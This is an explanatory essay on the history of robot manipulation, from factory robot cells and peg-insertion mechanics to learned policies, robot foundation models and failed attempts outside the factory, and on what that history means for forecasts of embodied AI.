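# What the history of robot manipulation teaches about forecasting embodied AI

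## What does it mean for a robot to handle objects outside the factory?

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, such as by grasping, placing, inserting, folding or assembling them. Robot arms have done such work in factories since 1961. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, which brought the number in operation to a record 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Yet for decades almost no robot could handle objects in a place that people had not arranged for it. This matters for forecasts of embodied AI, which senses and acts through a physical body such as an arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. Much of what people hope it will do, from laundry to building work, is manipulation in places not arranged for robots.

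### Manipulation and navigation

Roboticists have never quite agreed on what counts as manipulation. *Toward Robotic Manipulation* (Mason, 2018) tries several definitions. "Moving things other than itself" separates manipulation from locomotion, but it also includes automatic doors. Adding "through selective contact" excludes them because, unlike a hand, a door can't touch many different things in different ways to get different results. The final definition, an agent's control of its environment through selective contact, also covers wiping and polishing, where little moves. In plain terms, manipulation is changing the state of objects by contact.

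Navigation, getting from one place to another, allows larger errors than handling objects does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. A robot crossing a room has space to correct itself, and the error usually does no harm. A robot reaching for a glass with the same error would close its fingers on air or knock the glass over.

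Contact also brings forces, which a robot crossing a floor can mostly ignore. Mason's example is a robot writing on a blackboard by following a fixed path. If the board is slightly closer than expected, the chalk breaks; if it is slightly farther away, the robot writes in the air. The robot has to control how hard it presses as well as where its hand goes. Putting a peg into a hole is harder still, because the robot must position the peg to within the difference between the two diameters. That often takes more precision than the camera or the arm has. Friction can jam even a loose peg.

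Epoch AI adds that simulated training transfers to the real world more reliably for navigation than for manipulation, so engineers can develop much of a mobile robot's skill cheaply on a computer. Sales outside the factory are consistent with this. IFR counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, and the largest group, 117,000, went into transport and logistics, where the work is mostly moving goods from one place to another.

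### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous robots

Two identical arms can work quite differently, depending on who or what makes the decisions. A scripted robot repeats programmed motions without using what it senses to decide what to do. A human directly steers a teleoperated robot. An autonomous robot chooses its actions based on what it senses, with no human steering.

Scripted robots rely on what Mason calls programmed motion, the ability to carry any load bolted to the end of the arm through a specified movement with known accuracy, within limits of weight and reach. Welding and spray painting suit it well. When a robot paints a car body, software computes the sprayer's path from a geometric model of the car and a model of how paint settles, and the arm follows that path more precisely than a human painter could.

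Teleoperation is older than the industrial robot. Engineers built the first remotely operated arms in 1945 so that people could handle nuclear materials from behind a radiation barrier, and surgeons and bomb-disposal crews now use their descendants. Teleoperation also lets research engineers see what an arm or a hand can do when perception and judgement are not the limit, because a human supplies both.

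Most installed industrial robots are scripted. The international standard that IFR follows defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, and does not require it to sense or decide anything. Scripting makes economic sense where the product and its position are known, because an engineer can plan the whole movement in advance and has time to test it. Engineers are, as Mason puts it, "considerably smarter than their creations," and will usually plan the movement better than software deciding on the spot.

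SRI's *Manufacturing Next-generation Robotic Manipulation*, an article about a decade old, put system design, programming and installation at as much as 80 percent or more of the total cost of deploying a factory robot. A manufacturer can recover that up-front cost if a line makes the same part for years, but a household can't, because it has a hundred small jobs that each take a minute or two.

### The same cup in a factory and in a kitchen

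Suppose a robot's job is to pick up a cup. In a packing plant, the cup is always the same model and arrives upright at the same point on a belt every few seconds. Engineers choose a suction pad or a gripper with fingertips shaped to that cup, and program one path from belt to box. If the cups arrive a little out of line, a camera measures the offset and the software shifts the path. This is an engineered environment, a workplace arranged so that a robot handles the same objects in the same places.

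A home kitchen is an open environment, where objects and layout vary and nobody has arranged them for a robot. The cup may be a mug, a wineglass or a paper cup, and may be lying on its side in the sink under a plate. According to Mason, the robot now needs not only the arm but also a gripper that can hold many shapes and software that decides where to grasp, plans a path around the other dishes, and finds a stable way to put the cup down.

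Even then, making contact is difficult. As the fingers close, they block the camera's view of the cup, just when the robot most needs precise information. A sense of touch could provide it, but Mason judged in 2018 that neither the sensors nor the methods were ready. The right grip is also easier to demonstrate than to specify, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "how firmly to grasp a wet cup" as its example of such behaviour. If the cup is upside down, a robot that cannot turn objects within its fingers has to set the cup down and grasp it again.

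Research systems have managed each of these steps in some form. In a kitchen, a robot must do all of them in sequence with a cup its engineers never saw, and the owner may buy different cups next week. Mason calls the usual result "brittle", meaning that a variation a person would hardly notice is enough to make the robot fail.

Many workplaces are more varied than a factory but more controlled than a home kitchen. A warehouse may hold thousands of kinds of object, but its owner can keep the environment stable and the task simple. Epoch AI's clearest example of commercially deployed manipulation is picking items in warehouses.

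### How a robot learns from recorded demonstrations

Nobody can write rules for every kitchen, so much of robotics has turned to machine learning. The robot learns a policy, which is a program that turns what it senses into its next movement. One common method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to copy people.

A person first steers the robot through the job many times while a computer records the camera images, the position of the robot's joints and the commands that the person gave, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes. Engineers then choose a model, typically a neural network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes the trade-off here: the model must be rich enough to capture the expert's behaviour, but not so complex for the amount of data that it learns the accidents of the recordings. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, until its predictions match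 what the person did. In the probabilistic version, it minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | h, g)

over the recorded examples. Here *a* is the action the person took, *h* is what the robot had sensed up to that moment, *g* is the task, and π_θ(a | h, g) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The loss is low when the policy would probably have done what the person did. Nobody has to program the movements, or define a score for success.

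*TeleDex* (2026), a paper on a teleoperation tool, describes training a plain network on 120 recorded demonstrations. In each one, a simulated robot picked up a banana and then an orange and put them on a plate. The network succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, which is a decent result for so little data. But this test covered only one simulated task, and with so few attempts, the true success rate (the share of attempts completed without help) could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 92%.

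A policy that learns by copying people can fail because people do the same job in different ways. If it averages a grasp by the handle with a grasp by the rim, it may reach for a point between the two. Newer policies therefore learn a distribution over possible actions and draw one from it. They generate a short chunk of movement, carry out the first part, then observe the scene again and generate the next chunk.

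Drift is harder to fix. A slightly misaligned grasp puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrator rarely recorded, having not made that mistake, and there the robot is more likely to make another. Engineers can help by recording corrections in the situations the policy gets into, but as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out, feedback does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation.

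A robot foundation model is an attempt to widen the coverage with a policy pretrained on broad data, often from many robots and tasks, and then adapted to a particular job. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained theirs on around 20,000 hours of real-world data from nine configurations of two-armed robot. They then tested it on four robot platforms and 100 tasks, with 130 further recorded episodes for each task. "VLA" stands for vision-language-action. The model starts from one that already handles images and text, so it can take instructions in words.

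The approach comes from language models, where fine-tuning a large general model overtook training a small one for each purpose. Epoch AI sees early evidence of the same change in robotics. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with single-task models over 1,800 real-world and 47,000 simulated runs, and the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

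It is much less settled whether such models also achieve transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence, which builds these models, reports "first signs" of transfer in its announcement of *π0.7* (2026), including a robot that folded laundry although the training data held no laundry folding by that robot. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found in October that the most advanced systems manage complicated jobs that resemble their training data but will probably fail at jobs that do not. The two accounts are compatible, because transfer can be real and still be far too rare to rely on in an unfamiliar kitchen.

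### From a laboratory fragment to a product

"A robot can do this" can mean many things, so Epoch AI sorts tasks into five levels. The table illustrates the criteria with an imaginary robot that clears away used cups.

| Rung | Epoch AI's criterion | A cup-clearing robot on that rung |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task; core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings | Lifts a cup, but has never put one away |
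| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Moves one familiar cup from a marked spot to a rack |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Clears many kinds of cup in a mock kitchen, most of the time |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Works in a handful of cafés |
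| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's safety and quality thresholds | Cafés buy it because it pays |

There are tasks at every level of this ladder. In Epoch AI's assessment of early 2026, several kinds of navigation and some warehouse picking had reached the upper levels, while most household chores had not.

A video can show that a skill exists, which is enough to establish the lower rungs. The upper rungs depend on how often the robot succeeds, in how many places and at what cost, and a short clip shows almost nothing about any of these. If a robot succeeds one time in five and its makers film ten attempts, they have about an 89% chance of recording at least one success, and they need to publish only that one. The journalist James Vincent, who had toured humanoid factories, said on the radio programme Science Friday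 in December 2025 that many company videos are selectively edited or selectively presented.

Some videos do not show autonomy at all. Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They're Legit* reports that Elon Musk posted a clip of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, and viewers noticed that a person just off-screen was controlling it. Other makers then began adding "no teleoperation" to their videos. A later Optimus video ran at up to ten times real speed, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes 'Autonomous' Robot Look Cooler With Sped-Up Video*, though the speed was shown in the corner.

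Robot videos mislead partly because of what viewers assume. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica for *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person can do. In the same article, the researcher Sergey Levine suggested a better measure, "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real-world environments. Longer footage helps somewhat. The humanoid maker Figure released an uncut hour of a robot sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but that rate covers only one conveyor and one mix of packages.

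### The skill that did not travel

Factory arms were an early commercial success, and in 2018 Mason put annual sales of arms alone at more than $10 billion. The arms were strong and repeated a movement more exactly than any person could. But SRI observed that manufacturers put them in cages, where they largely stayed, while drones, delivery robots and robot vacuum cleaners dominated the new uses outside manufacturing. This happened even though it would have been reasonable to expect arms to spread to hospitals, building sites and homes as prices fell. Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007) had noted years earlier that robots were vacuuming living rooms and racing across deserts, but that many promising uses would stay out of reach without advances in manipulation.

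Weak or clumsy machinery does not seem to be the whole explanation. In 2012 the robotics blog Hizook discussed a well-known video of the PR1, a research robot from Stanford, working in an ordinary, unarranged setting. A person had steered the robot throughout, and the film appeared to be sped up many times over. The blog complained that viewers would mistake this for autonomy. But the video also showed that an arm of that period could do such work, slowly, when a human did the seeing and deciding. Industry had the arms and decades of experience programming them, but almost none of that experience helped a robot pick up an unfamiliar cup.

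## How did factories get useful work from robots that could barely sense?

The first industrial robot began work in 1961 on a task that required neither sight nor touch, and most factory robots since then have done similar tasks. Perception and dexterity were too hard to build into robots, so engineers rearranged the work so that robots didn't need them. This is expensive, and a factory has to pay for much of it again with each new task, which explains a good deal about where robots are used.

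### The first Unimate

In 1954 the inventor George Devol applied for a patent on what he called "Programmed Article Transfer". He and his business partner Joseph Engelberger turned the idea into a robot, the Unimate, and General Motors installed the first one in a parts plant in Ewing Township, New Jersey. It took hot castings out of a die-casting machine, which makes parts by forcing molten metal into a steel mould.

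The arm weighed nearly two tonnes and worked through a list of steps stored on a magnetic drum. Encoders on its joints measured its position. It had no sensor for locating the casting and didn't need one, because the mould produced the same shape at the same point, the same way round, each time it opened. The casting machine set the pace, so the arm only had to wait for a signal. It could also put the casting down fairly roughly, since the metal still had to cool and be trimmed. The heat and fumes made the job unpleasant and dangerous for people, which gave General Motors a reason to try an unproven machine.

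Die casting happened to provide all this. In most other jobs the parts arrive jumbled in a box, and engineers have to create the order that the mould provided. They do this by building a robot cell, which is a robot and the equipment that holds, feeds and guards the work.

### Inside a robot cell

Suppose a robot fits a steel pin into a cast pump housing. A conveyor brings the housing to a fixture, a rigid frame that holds it in place. A solid object can shift along three directions and turn about three axes, so the usual fixture touches it at six points: three under the base, two along one side and one at the end. Once a clamp presses the housing against all six, it can sit in only one position, so the robot doesn't need a camera to find it.

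Engineers mostly arranged parts before they reached the assembly robot. For example, a worker tips loose pins into a vibrating bowl, which shakes them up a spiral track. Ledges and gaps along the track knock misaligned pins back into the bowl, so the pins that leave are in single file and all point the same way. Someone has to shape the track for that particular pin, and a pin with a different head may need a new track. Some parts tangle or come in too many shapes for a bowl. SRI reported that robots had limited success picking single parts out of a disordered bin in the mid-2010s, and that this success came from using several robots to sort the parts in stages until they reached the assembly station in a uniform arrangement.

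The arm now has to reach the pin and then the hole. Its accuracy is how close it comes to a point given as coordinates, while its repeatability is how close it comes to a point it has visited before. A typical industrial arm may miss a given coordinate by a millimetre, because its links are never exactly as long as the software assumes and they sag a little under load. But it misses by nearly the same amount every time, so it returns to an earlier position within a few hundredths of a millimetre. Engineers therefore teach the robot its points. A technician steers the arm to the pin with a handheld control, stores the joint angles, and does the same at the hole. The recorded positions already include the arm's errors, which largely cancel out. This works only while the pin and the hole stay where they were during teaching, so the fixture and the feeder keep them there.

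The arm ends in a gripper made for the part. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the standard design, two parallel fingers that open and close, to the mid-1960s and says it is still the dominant robot hand. One German supplier, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties. For the pump cell, an engineer would cut a groove into each fingertip to match the pin, so that closing the fingers also centres it. Suction cups are the other common choice, and Brooks describes how soft packages and suction grippers have evolved together in parcel shipping. He says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

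Simple sensors time the robot's movements, so it doesn't need to watch the parts. One sensor detects whether a pin is at the end of the feeder track, and a switch on the clamp detects whether the clamp has closed. The controller lets the arm move only when both signals are on. A cell can run for years on a few such yes-or-no signals because the engineers have already ruled out nearly everything else that could happen. When something else does happen, such as a bent pin in the track, the cell stops and waits for a technician.

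Finally, factories put robots behind fences, because an arm that can't sense a part can't sense a person either. Opening the gate cuts the power. In January 1979, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, the arm of a one-tonne transfer vehicle struck and killed a worker named Robert Williams, the first person known to have been killed by a robot. By one account, he had climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand because an automated storage system had given wrong stock readings. Companies have since tried to sell robots that are easy to teach and safe to stand beside. These "collaborative" robots made up 10% of installations in 2023, and their numbers fell that year for the first time, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2024* (2024).

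### Getting the pin into the hole

Good fixtures and a repeatable arm are still not enough for a tight fit. A pin 20 mm across might have to go into a housing whose hole is only 0.02 mm wider. The arm returns to its taught position within perhaps 0.05 mm, and each housing differs slightly from the last, so the pin will often land on the rim. Machinists therefore cut a chamfer, a sloping edge around the mouth of the hole. If the chamfer is 1 mm wide, a pin that arrives almost 1 mm off will slide down the slope into the hole.

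Then tilt becomes the problem. A slightly tilted pin soon touches the hole in two places, at the rim on one side and at the pin's lower end on the other. If *d* is the diameter of the pin, *D* that of the hole, and *l* the depth reached so far, this happens when the tilt θ, in radians, is about

θ ≈ (D − d) / l

The pin can lean by 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees, at a depth of 4 mm, but by only a fifth of that at 20 mm. So the pin has to straighten as it goes in, and a rigid arm holding it at a fixed angle prevents that.

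If the push is off-centre or at an angle, the sideways forces at the two contacts can produce enough friction to cancel it. Engineers call this jamming, and pushing in a better direction frees the pin. Wedging is worse because pushing cannot free the pin and may damage the part. It can happen when the two contacts form at a depth less than μ*d*, where μ is the coefficient of friction, and the forces at the two points lock against each other. With μ at 0.2, this pin can wedge in the first 4 mm. It gets through safely if its tilt stays below (D − d)/μd, which is the same 0.3 degrees.

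A person fitting the pin would feel it catch and wiggle it. A robot could in principle do the same with a force sensor and fast software, but in the 1970s engineers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts found a mechanical solution. They put a springy joint, called the remote centre compliance, between the wrist and the gripper. Its flexible elements make the held part behave as if it were supported at its own tip. When the chamfer pushes the tip sideways, the whole pin shifts without tilting, whereas on an ordinary spring it would swing like a pendulum and tilt further. When the two contacts twist the pin, it turns about its tip and lines up with the hole. Contact forces that would have caused a jam now correct the error, without a sensor or computer. Japanese engineers built a similar idea into a whole arm at around the same time. Their SCARA robot yields a little sideways but is stiff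 vertically, which suits it to pushing parts down into place.

Passive compliance works only under certain conditions. The pin has to start within the width of the chamfer and within a small angle. The springs suit one length of pin, because a longer one puts the tip in the wrong place. The product also has to be designed with a chamfer. Peg insertion became routine in factories where engineers could guarantee these conditions, but this did not produce a robot that could put a key in an unfamiliar lock.

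### What it costs per part

Nearly everything in the pump cell exists for one pin and one housing. The economics follow from that:

cost per part = (robot + engineering for this task) / parts made + running cost

"Engineering" covers the fixture, feeder, gripper, programming, installation and testing. "Running cost" is the added cost of each further part, mainly power, maintenance and the technician who clears stoppages.

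In an example with invented round numbers, a robot costs $50,000, its engineering costs $200,000 (in line with SRI's 80% estimate), and running it costs 5 cents a part. A worker who costs $30 an hour and fits 100 pins an hour does the job for 30 cents a part.

| Illustrative case | Parts made | Robot and engineering, per part | Running cost, per part | Total per part | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
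| Long run | 2,000,000 | $0.125 | $0.05 | $0.175 | $0.30 |
| Short run | 20,000 | $12.50 | $0.05 | $12.55 | $0.30 |
| Short run, robot free of charge | 20,000 | $10.00 | $0.05 | $10.05 | $0.30 |

The robot breaks even at a million parts, and halving its price lowers that point only to 900,000. This fits what manufacturers told SRI, that the robot's price was not what held them back in most existing uses, though SRI thought an arm at $5,000 or less would open up many new ones. In a short production run, even a free robot loses by a wide margin.

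To match the worker's cost over 20,000 parts, the robot and the engineering together can cost at most $5,000. Reusing the arm reduces only the smaller of these two costs. An arm that worked through 50 such jobs, around 10,000 hours at the worker's pace, would add $1,000 of its price to each one. That leaves $4,000 for engineering, a fiftieth of the original budget. A robot able to see and adapt would have to close this gap by making setup cheaper, even if it ran more slowly than a scripted arm.

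The formula treats parts made by robots and by workers as equally good, although a robot's welds may be more consistent, and it puts no value on sparing people dangerous work. It also doesn't account for who does the engineering. Most small firms don't employ anyone who can design a cell, so they hire specialists called system integrators. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the robot industry, describes these integrators as often the bottleneck and says the share of companies using robots at all is still rather small.

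### Where five million robots work

Robots have been useful enough over the long run to support a very large industry. IFR counted 5 million robots in factories in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. China installed 354,000 that year, 59% of the world total, while the United States installed about 38,500 and Japan about 36,200. IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its recent forecasts have been too low. In 2024 it expected about 600,000 installations in 2027, but installations reached that level in 2025.

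Most robots go to industries that make large numbers of the same product. Müller assigns 24% of the robots installed worldwide in 2024 to electrical and electronics manufacturers, 23% to the car industry, 16% to metal and machinery, and only 4% to food and drink. The buyer's industry is unknown for another 14%. In China, the same three industries took more than 70% of the robots installed in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and installations in metal and machinery there rose by 44% in one year. Among installations whose industry is known, the car industry's share fell from 45% in 2013 to 30% in 2023, while the share of industries other than cars and electronics rose from 31% to 42%.

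The breakdown by task says more about manipulation. These are IFR's figures for the 541,000 robots installed in 2023:

| Task | Robots installed in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | 280,000 | 52% |
| Welding | 92,000 | 17% |
| Assembling | 47,000 | 9% |
| Cleanroom work | 31,000 | 6% |
| Dispensing, such as paint or glue | 16,000 | 3% |
| Processing, such as cutting or grinding | 6,000 | 1% |
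| Other or unspecified | 68,000 | 13% |

Half of the new robots move things between known places, roughly as the Unimate did. Fewer than one in ten do assembly, where parts have to fit together, and the number installed for it fell from 63,000 in 2021 to 47,000 in 2023. That decline may reflect the business cycle more than robots' dexterity, but assembly was already a small category in 2021.

Robots are still sparse relative to the workforce. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees and call it a new peak. (Müller gave 177 for 2024, so the two figures were probably not calculated on the same basis.) South Korea has 1,066. If the rest of the world reached that level with scripted robots alone, the number of robots would rise sevenfold without any advance in manipulation. A forecaster therefore learns little about dexterity from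 growth in the number of robots.

### What people still do by hand

The cell approach stops working with cables. A fixture can hold a housing because the housing is rigid, but a cable bends under its own weight and changes shape when the gripper touches it, so a robot holding one end has little information about where the other end is. Routing the cable also means threading it past other parts, often out of the camera's sight.

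In early 2026 Epoch AI put connecting the cables inside a PC case at the second-lowest of its five levels, and it knew of no robot that had attempted the whole job. The closest results each avoid some of the difficulties. A research robot inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but the connectors were rigid and easy to reach, and each took 27 seconds. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. This result is stronger because those connectors are attached to flexible cables, but the sockets are out in the open.

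Final assembly of a car combines several of these difficulties. Workers reach through the door openings to fit wiring, seals, trim and seats into a body that is often moving along a line. Many of the parts are soft. Successive cars may also have different options, so a factory that builds a million cars may fit any one version of a part far fewer times, and each version would need its own engineering. The engineering therefore costs more in total, and the cost of each version is spread over fewer cars.

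Better robot hands might not change manufacturing very much. Epoch AI sets out the view that factories have already divided their work between narrow automation, which does the specialised tasks, and people, who do the thinking, and that few bottlenecks of pure manual dexterity remain. This view seems at least partly right, because manufacturers have had sixty years to redesign products and lines around what scripted robots can do, and they automated the highest-volume jobs first. A company with a million identical pins to fit doesn't need a robot that can do other tasks too.

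The reply, which Epoch AI also gives, is that cheaper and more general robots could automate operations too small to justify a custom line, and that it is hard to predict what very different capabilities would make possible. The industry's own figures support this, at least for small firms. If most companies have no robots, often because integrators are scarce, then a lot of work remains that is repetitive enough for a robot but not enough to justify the cost of a cell. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that work needs dexterity and how much only needs cheaper setup. A more adaptable robot would offer little advantage if it needed months of training for each job. Epoch AI expects purpose-built automation to outperform a robot that has learned only a single task, so the case for adaptable robots depends on how cheaply they can switch to new tasks.

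## Why did attempts to take manipulation out of the factory stall before 2020?

Between 1961 and 2019, researchers and companies built robots meant to handle objects outside a factory cell. Several demonstrated what their makers intended, but almost none became a widely used product. Five explanations come up repeatedly: poor perception, poor motion planning, poor control of touch and force, high cost, and low speed. Six well-known attempts point to different explanations. The most successful home robot of the period, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, avoided the problem because it did not have to grasp anything.

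### Ernst's hand, 1961

In the year General Motors put the Unimate to work, Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, connected a mechanical hand to the TX-0, an early transistor computer. He wanted the hand to find objects on its own, which the Unimate could not do. Ernst used a servomanipulator, a motorised arm of the kind that people steered remotely, and had the computer steer it instead.

Ernst's hand had touch sensors but no camera because, in his words, "organs for vision are too difficult to build at the present time" (quoted in Nilsson 2009, *"Hand-Eye" Research*). A nine-statement program made the hand search a table for a box, remember its position, then search for blocks and put them in the box. The box and blocks could be anywhere on the table. According to Brooks, the hand also stacked blocks.

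Perception seems to have been the main obstacle. A hand that senses only by touch has to grope across the table to find objects, and each contact reveals little about their shape. Cost mattered too, because Ernst needed a research computer, while the Unimate needed only a magnetic drum. Researchers turned to cameras, but Nilsson notes that computers were best at analysing images of simple objects such as toy blocks, so researchers concentrated on stacking and unstacking those. They chose objects to suit the cameras, much as a factory arranges parts to suit the arm. Computer vision has long since moved beyond such simple objects, and ordinary software now recognises thousands of kinds of object in a photograph.

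### The PR2 and the towels, 2010

Cloth is harder for a robot to perceive than a block because it has no fixed shape. In 2010 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and his professor Pieter Abbeel, tried to make a robot fold towels it had never seen. They used Willow Garage's PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms and simple grippers, listed at about $400,000.

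Ness (2010), in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, explains that robots could already fold a towel from a known starting position using standard factory techniques. The difficulty was getting a towel out of a heap and into that position, which is roughly what a bowl feeder does for pins. The researchers' robot picked up a towel, held it in the air and turned it slowly in front of two cameras. Software looked for the corners using only the geometry of the cloth, so that colour and pattern would not affect the search. Once the robot held two neighbouring corners, it could fold the towel on a table, smooth it after each fold and add it to a stack.

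In *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010), Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their robot succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels, and also with a pile of five. That result suggests its true failure rate on towels was probably below 6%. But each towel took almost 25 minutes, according to *Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Cloth Manipulation* (2022). At that rate the robot would fold about 96 towels in a forty-hour week.

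NPR's *Robots Are Really Bad at Folding Towels* (2015) reported that the Berkeley group later cut the time to a minute and a half per towel, but the robot still did not spread to laundries. It could fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie. Finding a towel's corners does not help with a sock, so researchers had to work on other garments separately. Slowness was the obvious fault in 2010, but perception was still a problem after the robot became more than ten times faster. Even without that problem, its $400,000 price gave it little chance in a laundry. *SpeedFolding* (2022) describes a later two-armed robot that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with a 93% success rate, and today's laundry robots have improved on that.

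### The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2015

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched a contest for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. Twenty-three teams competed in the finals in June 2015, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), the department's own report. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The robots carried their own power, and the organisers deliberately degraded the link between each robot and its operators.

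Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, estimates that a person would have needed less than five minutes. By that estimate, the best robot took about nine times as long as a person would have, even with people helping it.

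The robots' human operators helped mostly with perception. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. It describes operators marking objects in camera images while software planned the footsteps and kept the robot balanced. Their help should have removed much of the perception problem that held back the towel robot, but many robots still fell or got stuck, and people had to rescue them.

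Operator errors caused many of the failures at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and the top six teams all made major ones. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an account by the team that completed seven tasks in 34 minutes, rates operator training as perhaps the most important part of preparation. Small changes also caused failures. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and other teams' routines worked in a replica of the course but not on the course itself. The hardware was fragile too. The Atlas humanoid from Boston Dynamics that Atkeson and colleagues used typically ran for hours, or at most days, before something broke, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time.

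Contact was another weakness. No robot held the stair rail or steadied itself on a door frame. Extra contacts make a task physically easier but give the software more to plan. Robots often fell because they had pushed or pulled themselves over. Jun Ho Oh, who led the KAIST team, told IEEE Spectrum that walking on two legs was not yet very stable. He put wheels on his robot's knees so it could kneel and roll.

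Erik Sofge's Popular Science article *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called the contest a failure, which seems fair for disaster response in 2015. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, of the teams that attempted every task, only two would have been useful at a site where nobody could rescue the robots. They saw better interfaces and training for operators as the most cost-effective improvement. Calvert, whose laboratory came second, puts more emphasis on the robots' reliance on operators, because a robot that needed a person to locate each object had to wait through the communication blackouts. The laboratory has since surpassed the 2015 results, and its current humanoid goes through doors and sorts objects automatically in tens of seconds.

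### The Amazon contests, 2015 to 2017

Amazon's warehouses already had robots that carried shelves to workers, but people still took the products off the shelves. Between 2015 and 2017 the company ran a yearly contest for robots that could do this. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first contest. The 26 teams knew all 25 products in advance, and each robot had 20 minutes to pick twelve of them, but about half the teams scored nothing.

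| | Task | Result | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 winner, Berlin | Pick 12 known items | 10 right, 1 wrong item, in 20 minutes | 30 |
| 2016 winner, Delft | Pick 12 items from a fuller shelf | About one item in six failed | About 100 |
| 2017 winner, Australia | Put away 16 items, then pick an order; half the items new | 14 put away and 9 picked, in 27 minutes | 51 |
| Human picker | Ordinary warehouse work | Very few mistakes | About 400 |

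The rate fell in 2017 partly because the job was harder. Teams saw the new items only 45 minutes before their run.

Speed alone might not have ruled these robots out, since a robot can work day and night. At 100 items an hour, the 2016 winner would handle 2,400 a day, three-quarters of what a person picks in an eight-hour shift. But if it failed on one item in six, someone would have to deal with 400 failures every day. Errors therefore look like the bigger problem for a warehouse owner, although the failure rate is based on only two failures in twelve, so the true rate could have been much better or much worse.

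The best teams avoided difficulties with planning and contact instead of solving them. The 2015 winner used only suction, which needs one area of contact, whereas fingers must press from opposite sides with forces that line up. It also reacted to its sensors as it moved instead of planning its motions. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) explains how a team won the last contest after doing badly the year before. The team had used an arm with seven joints, parts of which could hit the shelf even when the gripper moved in a straight line. They replaced it with a gantry, a frame on which the gripper slides along straight rails, and could then plan a movement in about 0.02 seconds.

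Perception was harder to avoid. Teams in 2015 ranked it the most difficult part of the contest, slightly ahead of grasping. Some of the trouble came from ordinary variation, such as a rubber duck that sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made it look different to the cameras. The organisers let teams choose which version to face, but a warehouse has to take whatever the supplier sends. By 2017, Morrison and colleagues could retrain their recognition software on seven photographs of each new item before a run, although its accuracy fell as the pile got more cluttered. Amazon then ended the contest. Commercial picking robots have since overtaken all three winners.

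### Baxter and Sawyer, 2012 to 2018

Rodney Brooks founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 to put robots in factories that could not afford a cell. Brooks, in *Robotics*, a talk from about that time, argued that robots would get cheaper once computation could replace mechanical precision. Ordinary factory arms are stiff and precisely machined, which costs money and makes them dangerous. The talk proposed a cheaper joint with a spring between the motor and the arm. The computer measures how far the spring has stretched and works out the force from

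F = −kx

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *x* is the stretch. Such an arm gives way when it bumps into someone, and software can correct for much of the error in its cheap parts.

Baxter, a two-armed robot with springs of this kind, went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000. It could work without a fence, and a worker could teach it a job by moving its arm, so the factory did not need a programmer. Sawyer, a smaller and more precise one-armed robot, followed in 2015. Brooks says that Rethink sold thousands of the two models to factories around the world, but the revenue was not enough to support a company that had raised about $150 million. Rethink closed in October 2018 after a planned sale of the company fell through, and the German company Hahn Group bought its patents and brand.

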